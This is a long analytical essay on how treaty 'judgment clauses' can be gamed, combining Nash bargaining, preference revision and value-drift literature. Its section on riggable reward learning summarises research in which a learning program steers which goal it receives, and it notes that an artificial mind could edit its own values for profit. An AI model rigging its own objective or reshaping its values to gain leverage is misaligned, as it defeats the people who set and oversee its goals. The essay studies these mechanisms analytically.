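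Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The agreement must be Pareto optimal. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. The units in which a party measures its values must not affect the agreement. Ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen must not change the one they choose. Kıbrıs notes that the rule can serve either as a prediction of how talks will end or as advice to an arbitrator.

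Suppose two parties are splitting 1 unit and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values a share x at x^a, and the second values the remainder at (1 − x)^b. A party with an exponent of 1 is neutral about risk, so it values an even chance of the whole unit as much as a guaranteed half. A party with an exponent of 0.5 is more cautious, and would accept a guaranteed quarter in place of that gamble. Nash's rule maximizes x^a(1 − x)^b. At the maximum, a/x = b/(1 − x), so the first party gets a/(a + b).

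If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the first party gets 1/3. If it raises a to 1, it gets 1/2.

The quantity a/x measures how much risk of a breakdown the first party would accept to get a little more. At an even split, the first party, with an exponent of 0.5, would accept about a 1 percent chance of losing everything to gain another hundredth of the unit. Its risk-neutral opponent would accept about 2 percent, so the opponent can demand more. When the first party gets 1/3 and the opponent gets 2/3, each would accept about 1.5 percent, and neither has the advantage.

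Even by its old, cautious standards, the first party gains from the change, since it valued 1/3 at about 0.58 and would have valued 1/2 at about 0.71. But it now also takes risks it would once have refused. If those risks make the talks fail more than about 18 percent of the time, the change leaves it worse off by its old standards.

### When both sides distort their values

The example reflects a general result. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's rule, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, concludes that a party can therefore increase its payoff by declaring itself less risk-averse than it is.

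The other side can do the same. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied a game in which each party reports its attitude to risk and Nash's rule then divides a single good. Whatever the other side reports, each party does best by claiming the least risk aversion the game allows. In the example, a/(a + b) rises with a for every value of b, so if neither may report an exponent above 1, both report 1 and they split the unit equally. The cautious party gains a sixth of the unit by lying, and its risk-neutral opponent loses that sixth because its true exponent is already 1 and it cannot report a higher one.

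Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that this result depends on letting parties report only caution or neutrality about risk. A negotiator willing to lie about risk might also claim to enjoy it. Gómez removes the limit and assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything if the two reports are too greedy to be combined in the usual way. In his example, truthful parties would split the goods 1/3 to 2/3, as above. When parties may report anything, every split that gives the cautious party between 1/4 and 1/2 can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own report. At each end of that range, one party values its share exactly as much as the coin toss.

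Whoever commits first can choose the point in the range. Nash's rule always gives a party at least half of the most it could get, measured by the values it reports. So if the neutral party commits to a report that values three quarters of the goods at only half as much as all of them, the cautious party can accept a quarter or leave the outcome to the coin. Although Gómez's result is about claims, it suggests why a party might prefer a real change. A party can quietly withdraw a claim, but if it has visibly changed and can't easily go back, the other side has much more reason to treat the matter as closed.

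Two parties who misstate their values may still reach the division that honest trade would have produced. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers two parties dividing several goods. It shows that when both are free to lie, one possible equilibrium is the division they would reach if each started with half of every good and they traded according to their true values, at prices that balance supply and demand.

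Kıbrıs extended this result to larger groups and to projects that everyone shares, such as a public building, under further assumptions about what the parties value. He warns that manipulation can also be wasteful, and gives an example of a shared project where the equilibrium leaves both parties worse off, by their true preferences, than another agreement would.

### When the agreement is itself a gamble

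In these examples, a party takes a risk only by holding out, since any agreement is better than none. A judgment clause is different, because B can sign it and later regret it. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that being risk-averse need not be a disadvantage in such cases. If an agreement might leave a cautious party worse off than no agreement, the other side has to offer better terms to get that party to sign.

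Suppose B pays A a yearly rent for the territory and earns 1 unit a year from each of the 60 regions that stays open to it. A won't accept a rent below 35. If B is sure that the clause will close 10 regions, it will pay up to 50. When both sides value each unit of money equally, Nash's rule puts the rent halfway between their limits, at 42.5. If B is sure that the clause will close 30 regions, it will pay at most 30, so there is no deal.

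Suppose B thinks A might reshape itself, and considers 10 and 30 equally likely. On average B can use 40 regions, so if it is risk-neutral it will pay up to 40, and the rent is 37.5. If A becomes stricter, B will lose 7.5 units a year. If B instead minds losing a unit twice as much as it values gaining one, it will pay at most about 36.7, and the rent falls to about 35.8.

So B benefits from being nervous or seeming to be, whereas the party splitting a unit benefited from seeming bold. A loses 5 units a year because of B's suspicion if B is neutral, and nearly 7 if B is nervous. An honest A would therefore like to prove before signing that it will not reshape itself, while a dishonest A has good reason to wait, because B would not sign if it learned that the clause would close 30 regions.

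Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the usual link between boldness and good terms is fragile even without this complication. The theorem of Kihlstrom and colleagues compares two parties, one of whom is more cautious than the other about every gamble. Rausser and Simon relax this condition very slightly by leaving out gambles that could end in a breakdown or a comparably bad agreement. They show that for any bargainer there is another who is more cautious about all the remaining gambles yet gets better terms against every opponent.

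Under Nash's rule, a party's bargaining strength depends on how it feels about the bad outcomes. A council might refuse to gamble a good settlement for a slightly better one, yet walk out rather than accept a poor one. It would bargain hard, although most observers would call it timid. A party that wanted to reshape itself for a negotiation would need to become less afraid of leaving without a deal, and would gain little from becoming braver in general.

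### Selling waivers

Once B has signed, A no longer needs to impress it. Suppose the current-version rule applies and the rent is 42.5, because B expected to lose 10 regions. A then changes itself so that it would sincerely judge B's plans cruel in 30 regions. B loses another 20 units a year, which turns its yearly profit of 7.5 into a loss of 12.5. If B has built cities on the land, it may not be able to leave.

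A can now offer to release B from the promise in the 20 extra regions, for a fee. Using each region is worth 1 unit a year to B, so A can charge up to 20 units a year. If they agree, B carries out its plans in 50 regions, as both sides originally expected, and the animals there are no better off than they would have been. The only lasting effect is a yearly payment from B to A.

Charging for a release is legitimate, and so is applying one's latest standards where the agreement allows it. Combining them is a problem because A can create a restriction it never wanted in order to sell its removal. A could repeat this by coming to object to other practices in the same regions, which would give it new waivers to sell. The word "cruel" somewhat limits what A can object to, but a party that chooses its own moral outlook can stretch the word a long way.

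### The new A may not want to sell

The scheme has a weakness that a lie would not have. If A has really changed, it now thinks B's plans are cruel and may refuse to permit them at any price B would pay.

Suppose the new A minds B's plans as much as it would mind losing a certain amount of money per region each year. It won't sell a waiver for less than that amount, and B won't pay more than 1. If they settle halfway between these limits, as under Nash's rule, the results for all 20 regions are as follows.

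| How much the new A minds, per region | Lowest fee it would accept | Fee they agree | The new A's gain by its own standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 22 | No sale | None |

The old A cared only about the money, so it would most like a successor that minds losing the land almost as much as B values having it. Such a successor would get the highest price and still sell. But if it minds slightly too much, it won't sell, and A collects nothing.

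To choose well, the old A needs to know what the regions are worth to B. Suppose each region is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 1.2 to B. A successor that minds at 0.9 sells only when the value is 1.2, for a fee of 21, so it earns 10.5 on average. A successor that minds at 0.4 sells at either value, for 12 or 16, and earns 14 on average. If A doesn't know what the regions are worth to B, it should therefore change itself only moderately.

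A's new conviction would also apply to its own farmers, so A will want to stop any who keep animals in the ways it now objects to. Suppose their farms earn 30 units a year. If A closes them to be consistent, it gives up 30 to collect at most 19. A could leave the farms open if it were only lying about its conviction, but they would then be evidence of the lie.

All this assumes that A can change its convictions at will. A state would have to work through schools, sermons and laws, perhaps for several generations, and the people who planned the change would not live to see a waiver sold. An artificial mind that can edit its own values might do it in an afternoon. Either way, the old A has reason to make the change only if it approves of how the new A will act on its new values. If the new A is likely to close the regions and keep them closed, an old A that wants money has no reason to create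 it.

### Adopting a preference because it pays

Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent could carry out such a plan. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that one could. His main example is the Deterrence Dilemma. A nuclear power wants as little harm as possible, and its enemy will attack unless the power intends to retaliate and would do so. But retaliating after an attack would only kill more people, so the power has a strong reason to form the intention and, it seems, no reason ever to carry it out.

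MacIntosh contrasts three responses, including those of the philosophers David Gauthier and Mark Vorobej. Gauthier thinks the power should adopt a disposition to retaliate because having it prevents attacks. If an attack comes anyway, he thinks retaliating is rational because it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt. Vorobej argues that since retaliating would be irrational, intending to retaliate is too, so a rational power that hates harm cannot deter anyone this way.

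Unlike Gauthier, MacIntosh keeps the ordinary view that a rational action is one that best serves the agent's preferences at the time. He concludes that the power should change its preferences so that, if attacked, it would prefer to retaliate for its own sake. Its old preferences justify adopting the new one, which in turn justifies retaliating. In his illustration, the new preference has a 99 percent chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1 percent chance of ending in 100. On average, that avoids about 98 harms, compared with the 50 that the power would spare by refusing to retaliate.

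MacIntosh argues that the power need not drop its new preference when deterrence fails, even though the preference has then lost its purpose, because the reason for acquiring a preference doesn't determine what kind of preference it is. A man might take up chess to please his father-in-law and come to love the game. When the father-in-law dies, the man loses his original reason for playing but still wants to play.

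This reply also explains why the new A might refuse to sell. Even if A acquired its concern for calves cynically, the concern is now real, and B can't remove it by pointing out where it came from. The nuclear power wants a successor that no one can persuade to change its mind, but an A that hopes to sell waivers wants one that will accept payment. MacIntosh's method allows this, since the old A could adopt a ranking in which closing a region matters but 0.95 units matter more. The old A would have to get the whole ranking right in advance, because it can't correct the new A's choices afterwards.

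Gregory Kavka thinks that an agent in this position arranges to be "corrupted". It may have good reason to submit to the change, as it might to surgery, but it becomes irrational by its earlier standards. MacIntosh agrees that an agent would be corrupted if it came to act against its own preferences or held contradictory ones. But he thinks that an agent whose new preferences are consistent with each other is as rational as it was before, and that the change wasn't irrational by its old preferences, because they gave it reason to change.

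In Kavka's Toxin Puzzle, someone offers you a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a while. You will have the money before you need to drink. It seems you can't form the intention, because you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. MacIntosh advises changing your preferences so that you prefer to drink, collecting the money, and then drinking. He allows that some people may be unable to change their preferences this way, but says this would be a limit of their psychology and wouldn't make the change irrational.

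He also thinks such changes occur in ordinary life. For example, a teenager who wants to be accepted may learn that others will accept him only if he stops caring what they think, so his wish for approval gives him a reason to lose that wish.

MacIntosh's argument helps A less than it first appears to, because he exempts beliefs from it. He says that belief should follow evidence, and that someone who believes something because he will be paid for it is irrational by the standards that apply to beliefs. A judgment clause depends on what A would conclude about cruelty, and a conclusion looks more like a belief than a preference. If A has trained itself to call a harmless pen cruel because that conclusion benefits it, it resembles the person who is paid to believe. B could then say that A's new view is not a conclusion on reflection.

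The reply isn't decisive, since philosophers disagree about whether moral judgments are beliefs. If calling something cruel mainly expresses an attitude, A has only changed its attitudes, and MacIntosh's defense applies. He tries to extend his argument to people who think that things are objectively good or bad, suggesting that if it is truly good to prefer retaliation, then retaliation itself may become good in those special circumstances. He recognizes that this may seem implausible, and it seems more so here, because it would mean that a way of keeping calves becomes crueler because A would profit from thinking so.

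MacIntosh also recommends changing as little as possible. The nuclear power should keep hating harm except when it retaliates against an attacker that its threat could have deterred. Likewise, A should come to object to closed pens only in B's regions, which would spare A's own farmers. MacIntosh would call this coherent, since a party may have different preferences about two situations if they differ in any respect. But a closed pen is equally cruel on both sides of a border. The more narrowly A tailors its new attitude to the agreement, the less the change burdens A and the less the result looks like a judgment about cruelty.

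MacIntosh's argument applies only to agents whose strongest preferences favor the change. A party that cares most about keeping its present character has no reason to change it, whatever others offer. B may therefore want to know how much A cares about keeping its character, as well as how A feels about calves.

### Reflection that helps both sides

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a mathematical argument against both sides arriving at a deal with fixed values and refusing to think further. That would be the safest course if every change of values before a deal were a maneuver. They study a party that doesn't yet know its own values in detail and stops to work them out, which they call refinement.

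In their opening example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, they see only a choice between dividing the orange and fighting for all of it. On reflection, the arborist realizes that she wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker realizes that he wants the rind for his pastries. Both can then have everything they care about.

London and Mohseni prove a version of this for Nash's rule. Two parties begin by splitting what looks like a single resource. Through refinement, each party learns that the resource has two parts, which they can divide separately, and how much weight that party itself puts on each. If there is some chance that their weights differ, each party expects a better result after refinement than before.

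Suppose two villages share a valley. One puts a weight of 0.8 on grazing and 0.2 on fishing, and the other has the opposite weights. If they split everything in half, each gets a value of 0.5. If they discover their weights before dividing anything, the first village takes all the grazing, the second takes all the fishing, and each gets 0.8.

The gains need not be even. If the second village's weights are instead 0.6 for grazing and 0.4 for fishing, Nash's rule gives the first village five sixths of the grazing and the second village the rest of the grazing and all the fishing. The first village gets about 0.67, and the second still gets 0.5. London and Mohseni say that when the product of the gains rises, the form of Nash's rule ensures that both sides benefit. Here the product rises from 0.25 to 0.33, but the second village gains nothing. Their theorem is safer as a claim about what each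 side can expect before it knows how its reflection will turn out. Neither village can lose in an example this simple, because Nash's rule always gives each side at least half of the most it could get, and each began with half.

A and B could use refinement to reduce what B gives up under their clause. They might discover that A objects to B's plans in the 10 regions only because the herds would spend the winter in closed pens. If B can do without the pens by giving up 0.2 units per region, it loses 2 units a year instead of 10. A gets all the protection it asked for, and it can reasonably ask for a share of the 8 units that B saves.

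London and Mohseni's proof assumes that a rational party's present valuation of an option must equal the average of the valuations it expects to reach after thinking harder. The party may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction, because then it should have changed it already. This assumption also distinguishes refinement from strategic reshaping. If A now bars 10 regions, it might think reflection is equally likely to lead it to bar 6 or 14, whereas if it plans to reshape itself, it already knows that it will bar 30.

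London and Mohseni's results have limits that matter for long agreements. The parties refine commitments they already hold, so the proof doesn't cover a party whose experiences give it different values. The bargaining result assumes that thinking uses no resources and that the two sides share the same beliefs about probabilities. London and Mohseni leave for later work what a party reveals to the other side by announcing that it intends to reflect.

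That question would matter a great deal to B. If A withdraws for a year of reflection and comes back objecting to 30 regions, B sees only the result. A might have expected to object to about 10 and been surprised, or it might have chosen 30 before it started. To tell which, B would need to know what A expected at the start of the year, and A would have had little reason to write that down.

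## Does naming the version that signed solve the problem?

The main appeal of the signing-time rule is that B doesn't need to know why A came back stricter from its year of reflection, because nothing A does after signing can change what the signatory would have concluded. How far this protection extends depends on what counts as a party steering a clause, which some work on machine learning defines precisely.

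### A child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study programs that have to learn what to aim at while already pursuing it. Such a program learns a reward function, a rule that gives every possible course of events a score, and tries to get the highest score it can under whatever rule it ends up with.

In the running example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer for good. Banking is easier to succeed in than medicine, so a child who aims for banking scores 10 and one who aims for medicine scores 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

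If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants a high score asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process riggable because the learner's actions can change the average of the aims it might end up with, weighted by their probability. If the learner can't change that average, the process is unriggable.

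Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, regardless of what the other would say. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's career still depends on whom it asked, though the child can't know beforehand which choice leads to banking.

If the parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals an answer that already existed. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable, because the aim depends entirely on facts that the learner can't affect. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

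A game of chess shows why a process that nobody can bias on average may still be open to manipulation. If a coin lands heads, a program plays White and wants White to win, and if it lands tails, the program plays Black and wants Black to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse what it will want without changing which side it will play. The chance that it ends up wanting White to win is one half either way. But a program that makes the switch always wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve than a win.

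The current-version rule is riggable in this sense, because A can expect to bar 10 regions if it stays as it is and 30 if it reshapes itself.

The chess problem can arise in an agreement too, though the example is more contrived. Suppose the next century is equally likely to be wet or dry. In a wet century B would want closed pens in 10 regions, and A would come to think closed pens cruel. In a dry century B would want to fence off the wells in those regions, and A would come to think that cruel instead. B loses 10 regions in either case. If B's missionaries could reverse A's reactions, A would still be equally likely to object to pens or to fenced wells, but B would never lose a region.

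The signing-time rule is uninfluenceable once A and B have signed. The arbitrator may be unsure what the signatory would have concluded, and new evidence may change the estimate, but neither party can change the fact being estimated. B can still reduce the number of closed regions by behaving better. If it gives up closed pens and the signatory would have had no other complaint, the regions open. This isn't rigging, because B has changed how it treats the calves, not the standard it is judged by.

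Riggable processes also waste resources. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet by either a banker's or a doctor's standards, the child would have done better to ask its father and avoid the penalty. If voters judge a town council only by its latest targets, the council might likewise pay consultants to find easier ones.

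### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process, which they explain using an envelope. If we tell a program to pursue whatever aim somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the aim. If we tell it to pursue whatever aim the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the aim that the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the program on. The program can still write in the envelope, but its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

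The envelope from an hour ago corresponds to the signing-time rule, and the envelope in an hour's time to the current-version rule. The last instruction suggests a fifth rule, in which a judgment clause refers to what A would conclude today if it had never had anything to gain from the clause. Such a clause would take account of A's ordinary changes, including those that came from studying animals, but ignore changes it made for profit. It would be hard to find out what that A would think because, unlike the signatory, it never existed, so no archive has a record of it.

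The remedy also changed a program's behavior in a small experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. They put the program on a grid of twelve squares, next to a pile of money that stood for becoming a banker and a stethoscope that stood for becoming a doctor. The parents were on other squares, with the father nearer, and each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The ordinary program adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first. The program with the remedy pursued whatever the mother would have said if asked, whether or not it went to see her.

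When the mother was certain to say "banker", the second program took the money at once and scored 9.9. The ordinary program scored 9.5 because it first had to walk over and hear her say it. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary program avoided them. Without asking, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the money and calculated its score as 4.9. By the parents' actual opinion, it scored −0.1, while the program that went straight for the stethoscope scored 0.9.

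One reason to write "what A would conclude" into a clause, rather than "what A has ruled", is that B then gains nothing by not asking A. If B had to avoid only what A had condemned when B asked, B would do better never to ask.

In another run, each parent's answer was a matter of chance. The ordinary program asked the father because he was closer. By its own scoring it averaged 5.2, slightly more than the 5.0 of the program that asked the mother, but it averaged only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answers. Armstrong and colleagues had chosen her answers as the standard, and nothing in the mathematics makes her a better judge of careers than the father. A clause that closed whichever regions a meteorite had struck before the signing would also be uninfluenceable. So A and B can use the test to show that the signing-time rule is hard to steer, but they need other reasons to think that the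 signatory is a good judge of cruelty.

The comparison with agreements also fails in one respect. The program benefits from finding the right answer because it will score itself by that answer, while A and B only want the arbitrator to rule their way. B can't change what the signatory would have thought, but it could burn the letters that show it, and A could forge some. Both would benefit from depositing copies of the records with several neighbors at signing.

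### "As we actually are"

Philosophers developed a similar device to deal with a worry about values. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He notes that this raises the question of who "we" are. The definition also seems to make values depend on our psychology, so that if we had been built differently, different things would have been good. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply this, but "comes too close for comfort."

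Adding a few words to a definition can tie it to our actual dispositions. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, compares two definitions of "funny". On one, a thing is funny if it is disposed to amuse us. On the other, it is funny if it is disposed to amuse us as we actually are. Both count *The Simpsons* as funny today. If everyone's sense of humor had changed and the program amused nobody, it would not be funny by the first definition but would still be funny by the second. López de Sa thinks most of us prefer what the first definition says about this case, and he argues that values in general work the same way. He reads Lewis's theory as being of the first kind too, so on his reading it does not tie values to our actual dispositions.

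The added words look more attractive when the subject is cruelty. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, imagines a world where people approve of torture for fun, perhaps because something in the atmosphere has changed their characters. If an act is wrong only when the people living then would disapprove of it, torture for fun is permissible there, which Vallentyne says strikes us as crazy. If we fix the judges as people like us, the act stays wrong, and we can call those people depraved. A wanted much the same protection if it asked for the clause to guard against its own future indifference.

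The obvious objection is that a later A can also say that "cruel" means cruel to us as we actually are, and mean itself. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a paper from the same symposium as Lewis's, makes the point with a person who cares about justice and dislikes the version of himself who cares only for himself. It is no comfort to him to learn that his dislike extends to imaginary versions of himself, because the selfish version dislikes him in return. Smith compares this with a citizen of Leningrad who disapproves of a Berliner for loving Berlin. If the just and selfish attitudes differ only as those two loves do, neither person is making a mistake, and neither has any business disapproving of the other.

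This is a serious objection to a theory of morality. Smith responds by looking for principles that any rational being would have to accept, which would mean that one of the two versions is reasoning badly. But an agreement doesn't need to show that the signatory is morally superior to its successors. The later A can say the same thing about itself that the signatory said, and it will be right about any agreement it signs. But repeating those words doesn't make B's old promise refer to the later A. Someone who writes in May "I will repay what I owe you today" has promised to repay only the May debt, even if the lender reads the letter aloud in December after lending more. Vallentyne describes accounts of morality that work this way, in which the relevant attitudes are those of the speaker's society when the speaker makes the claim.

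He also argues that if an account fixes the judges once and for all, wrongness no longer depends on anybody's responses in an interesting way, a conclusion A may not like. The responses only pick out some feature of actions, such as causing needless pain, and wrongness is that feature. He compares this to the word "water". People may have picked out water as the clear stuff in their rivers, but what they picked out was H2O, and water would still be H2O even if the rivers later ran with something else. Someone who promised in 1700 to supply a village with water would not keep the promise by sending that other liquid in 1900.

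If Vallentyne is right, a judgment clause under the signing-time rule amounts to a definition that nobody has written out. A's later citizens have no say in what it covers, though they can still release B. A's lawyers should not tell them that the clause holds B to their own moral judgment.

Vallentyne also allows that the judges may disagree among themselves. Some acts would then be neither permissible nor impermissible, because the judges neither all approve nor all disapprove. A philosophical theory can tolerate a modest number of such cases, but an arbitrator has to rule on them, and some will arise if A was a nation at signing. Suppose all of A's 100 councillors at signing would have condemned B's plans in 8 regions, and 55 of them would have condemned the plans in 2 more. The signatory bars the plans in 10 regions if a majority speaks for A, but in only 8 if the council has to be unanimous.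 Naming the version that signed doesn't settle which rule applies, so the drafters also need to state how that version made decisions.

### Changing before the signing

The signing-time rule stops A from gaining by changing itself after signing, but A could change itself before. If B noticed, it would offer less or walk away. But a council might adopt its stricter outlook in the last months of the talks and keep quiet about it until the treaty was signed. B would then have agreed to terms based on the council it had known for years.

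The parties could therefore choose an earlier base date, and define "cruel" by what A would have concluded ten years before the talks began. Insolvency law offers a precedent. When a company fails, courts in many countries can undo certain payments made during a set period beforehand, because a company that expects to fail may try to pay its friends before its other creditors can claim. The period is usually longer for payments to insiders, such as directors, who would have known sooner. This reasoning applies fairly well to treaties, since the people who plan one also know about it before anyone else. One difference is that a court can order a recipient to return a payment, whereas nobody can make A think as it used to. But nobody needs to, because the base date only has to make A's newer opinions irrelevant to what B owes.

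A party that planned far enough ahead could also reshape itself before the base date. But it would then have to live as the stricter A for more than ten years before signing. The change would be hard to hide, because B could watch it in A's laws, farms and courts.

An earlier base date also protects A. B might have spent the years before the talks persuading A's citizens that animals feel little pain, and B would benefit from that under the signing-time rule. If the base date came before those years, B would gain nothing unless it had foreseen the agreement early enough to start persuading them before that date.

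An early base date can hurt an honest party. If A came to object to closed pens five years before the talks, for good reasons and without B in mind, a base date ten years before the talks excludes that objection. A can deal with this by telling B about the change and asking for a sentence on closed pens. This seems a reasonable burden, since A knows its view has changed and B doesn't. But the date can't be so early that A hadn't yet heard of the animals in B's regions, or didn't yet exist as a united country, because the arbitrator would then be asking about a party with few opinions on the subject.

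The parties will also argue over the date once they know what it implies. If A would have barred 7 regions thirty years ago, 9 twenty years ago and 10 today, the choice of date changes how many regions are barred. Choosing the date by a general formula before anyone has looked into A's past would avoid some of this arguing.

### Teaching the signatory

Whatever base date the agreement uses, someone must teach the signatory about practices it never heard of, and the lessons can include the teacher's opinions. A lecturer paid by B might describe a new kind of barn by its warmth and clean floors, while one paid by A might begin with the calves that died in it. A party that can choose the teacher can therefore influence the signatory's judgment.

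Forethought discusses this for institutions that could preserve a whole mind, either by emulating a human brain on a computer or by building an artificial one. Digital storage can correct its own errors, so the copy need not decay over millions of years. The greater danger is that the mind changes as it learns. Forethought points out that humans seem to store their values in a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and that if artificial minds do the same, a new experience might unintentionally shift their values. A mind that had answered A and B's questions for three centuries might have drifted as far as A has.

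The proposed solution is to restart the mind from its original state for each hard question and teach it only what it needs to judge that case. The restarted mind has had no earlier chance to drift, and it can't tire of the subject as a council might. The arbitrator can also put the question to several fresh copies taught in different ways, as Forethought proposes, and take a majority vote.

Suppose the arbitrator restarts nine copies of the signatory to judge B's latest plans. A's teachers instruct three, B's teachers three, and a neutral neighbor's teachers three. The copies taught by B would close 6 regions, those taught by the neighbor would close the same 6 and 4 more, and those taught by A would close all 10 and another 4. Closing a region takes five votes, so the first 6 close unanimously, the next 4 close by six votes to three, and the last 4 stay open with only three votes to close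 them. The same 10 regions would close if the neighbor had taught every copy. If B could add three more copies of its own, the vote on the middle 4 would tie at 6–6, and without a majority they would open. The agreement must therefore specify how many copies each group of teachers instructs.

Voting does not correct a bias that all the lessons share. For example, if facts about B's farms come only from those farms, every copy learns them from B.

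Forethought lists some signs that a mind's judgments may have gone wrong. A mind might endorse an option that a less informed version of itself strongly rejects, or copies with different experiences might be unable to resolve a disagreement. These signs are reasons to look more closely, but they can't settle the matter, because a person who learns something important will often disagree with her less informed self. The arbitrator could teach the copy in stages and record its opinion after each. If its opinion changed when it learned how calves show pain, that looks like learning. If it changed after a moving film that contained no new facts, B has a fair complaint, although A could answer that the film helped the copy imagine what it already knew.

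Forethought also says that a cautious institution could keep its minds away from anything that might shift their values and, in the extreme case, stop all philosophical inquiry. That would suit a party that wanted its standard never to change, but it fits a judgment clause badly. The clause depends on what A would conclude on reflection, and a mind that isn't allowed to hear new arguments can hardly reflect.

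The copy should also not know what depends on its answer. If it learned that its descendants could sell waivers for every region it closed, it would have the same reason to be strict that the present A has. The arbitrator could describe the practices without naming the parties, though a clever copy might guess why it had been restarted.

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and a state or church has no single mind to store, so "restarting" most signatories would mean asking a panel of historians to argue as the signatory would have. Several panels could work from different selections of records, and the same safeguards would apply. But the historians would bring their own century's opinions, which a restarted mind would not have.

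### Requiring two versions to agree

The signing-time rule may also preserve the signatory's mistakes, such as caring about horses but not pigs. A compromise would give the present A some say without letting it change the clause on its own. For example, B might have to stay out of a region only if both the signatory and the present A would object.

The table shows what this does if the signatory would bar 10 regions and A has since become stricter, become laxer, or changed its concerns. In the last case, the present A still objects to 4 of the original 10 regions and to 20 others.

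| Rule | A now bars 30, including the 10 | A now bars 5 of the 10 | A now bars 4 of the 10 and 20 others | Who gains if A changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing-time rule | 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Both versions must object | 10 | 5 | 4 | B, if A becomes laxer |
| Either version may object | 30 | 10 | 30 | A, if it becomes stricter |
| Current-version rule | 30 | 5 | 24 | Either, depending on the direction |

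The hybrid rule, which requires both versions of A to object, protects B from a stricter A just as well as the signing-time rule does. If A becomes laxer, B may go ahead in 5 more regions, as if A had granted a release. But A can refuse to grant a release or ask for money in return, whereas under the hybrid rule B gains permission as soon as A's opinion changes. A persuasion campaign that halved A's objections would therefore benefit B without further negotiation, and A would have no protection from its own future indifference, even if it had wanted some.

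The last case is worse for A. It cares about animals as much as before and has only come to worry about different practices, but it keeps 4 of the 10 regions and gets none of the 20 it now cares most about. A signing-time rule with an ordinary power of release would let A keep the 6 regions it no longer worries about and trade them for some of those 20. If each region is worth 1 unit a year to B, B should be willing to trade 6 of the 20 for them.

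Letting either version object makes up for what the signatory failed to see about pigs, but A could still change itself for profit. A cap like the one B might want under the endorsed-change rule would limit the damage.

### Moving the reference version together

A and B could also start with the version that signed as the reference and agree that they can replace it by mutual consent, much as states can agree on a new interpretation of a treaty. For instance, they might meet every fifty years to decide whether the reference should remain A as it was at signing or become A as it is now.

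Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. That applies here because the standard now depends on what A and B do, but neither can change it alone. Suppose the present A would close 4 more regions than the signatory. Closing them costs B 4 units a year and is worth 6 to A, so they might settle on a yearly payment of 5. Each then gains 1 unit by its own estimate, and B has agreed to the stricter standard. A could also pay for the 4 closures without changing the reference version. Changing the version also changes who judges practices that don't exist yet, so B would want a higher payment or a cap.

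The result depends on the rule for what happens when A and B fail to agree. If the last agreed version stays in force, A keeps its 10 regions and neither side gains by refusing to talk. If the clause lapses unless both renew it, B can refuse and use all 60. If the present A's judgment applies by default, A can become as strict as it likes and then refuse. Only the first default keeps the protection that the signing-time rule gave.

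Requiring consent doesn't protect A if B wins over A's negotiators and asks for the update while they still favor B. A waiting period would help. If an update took effect only when both sides approved it again thirty years after the first vote, a short campaign or a passing enthusiasm would rarely be enough to change the agreement. But A would also have to wait thirty years to protect the pigs in B's regions, even if both sides already agreed that it should.
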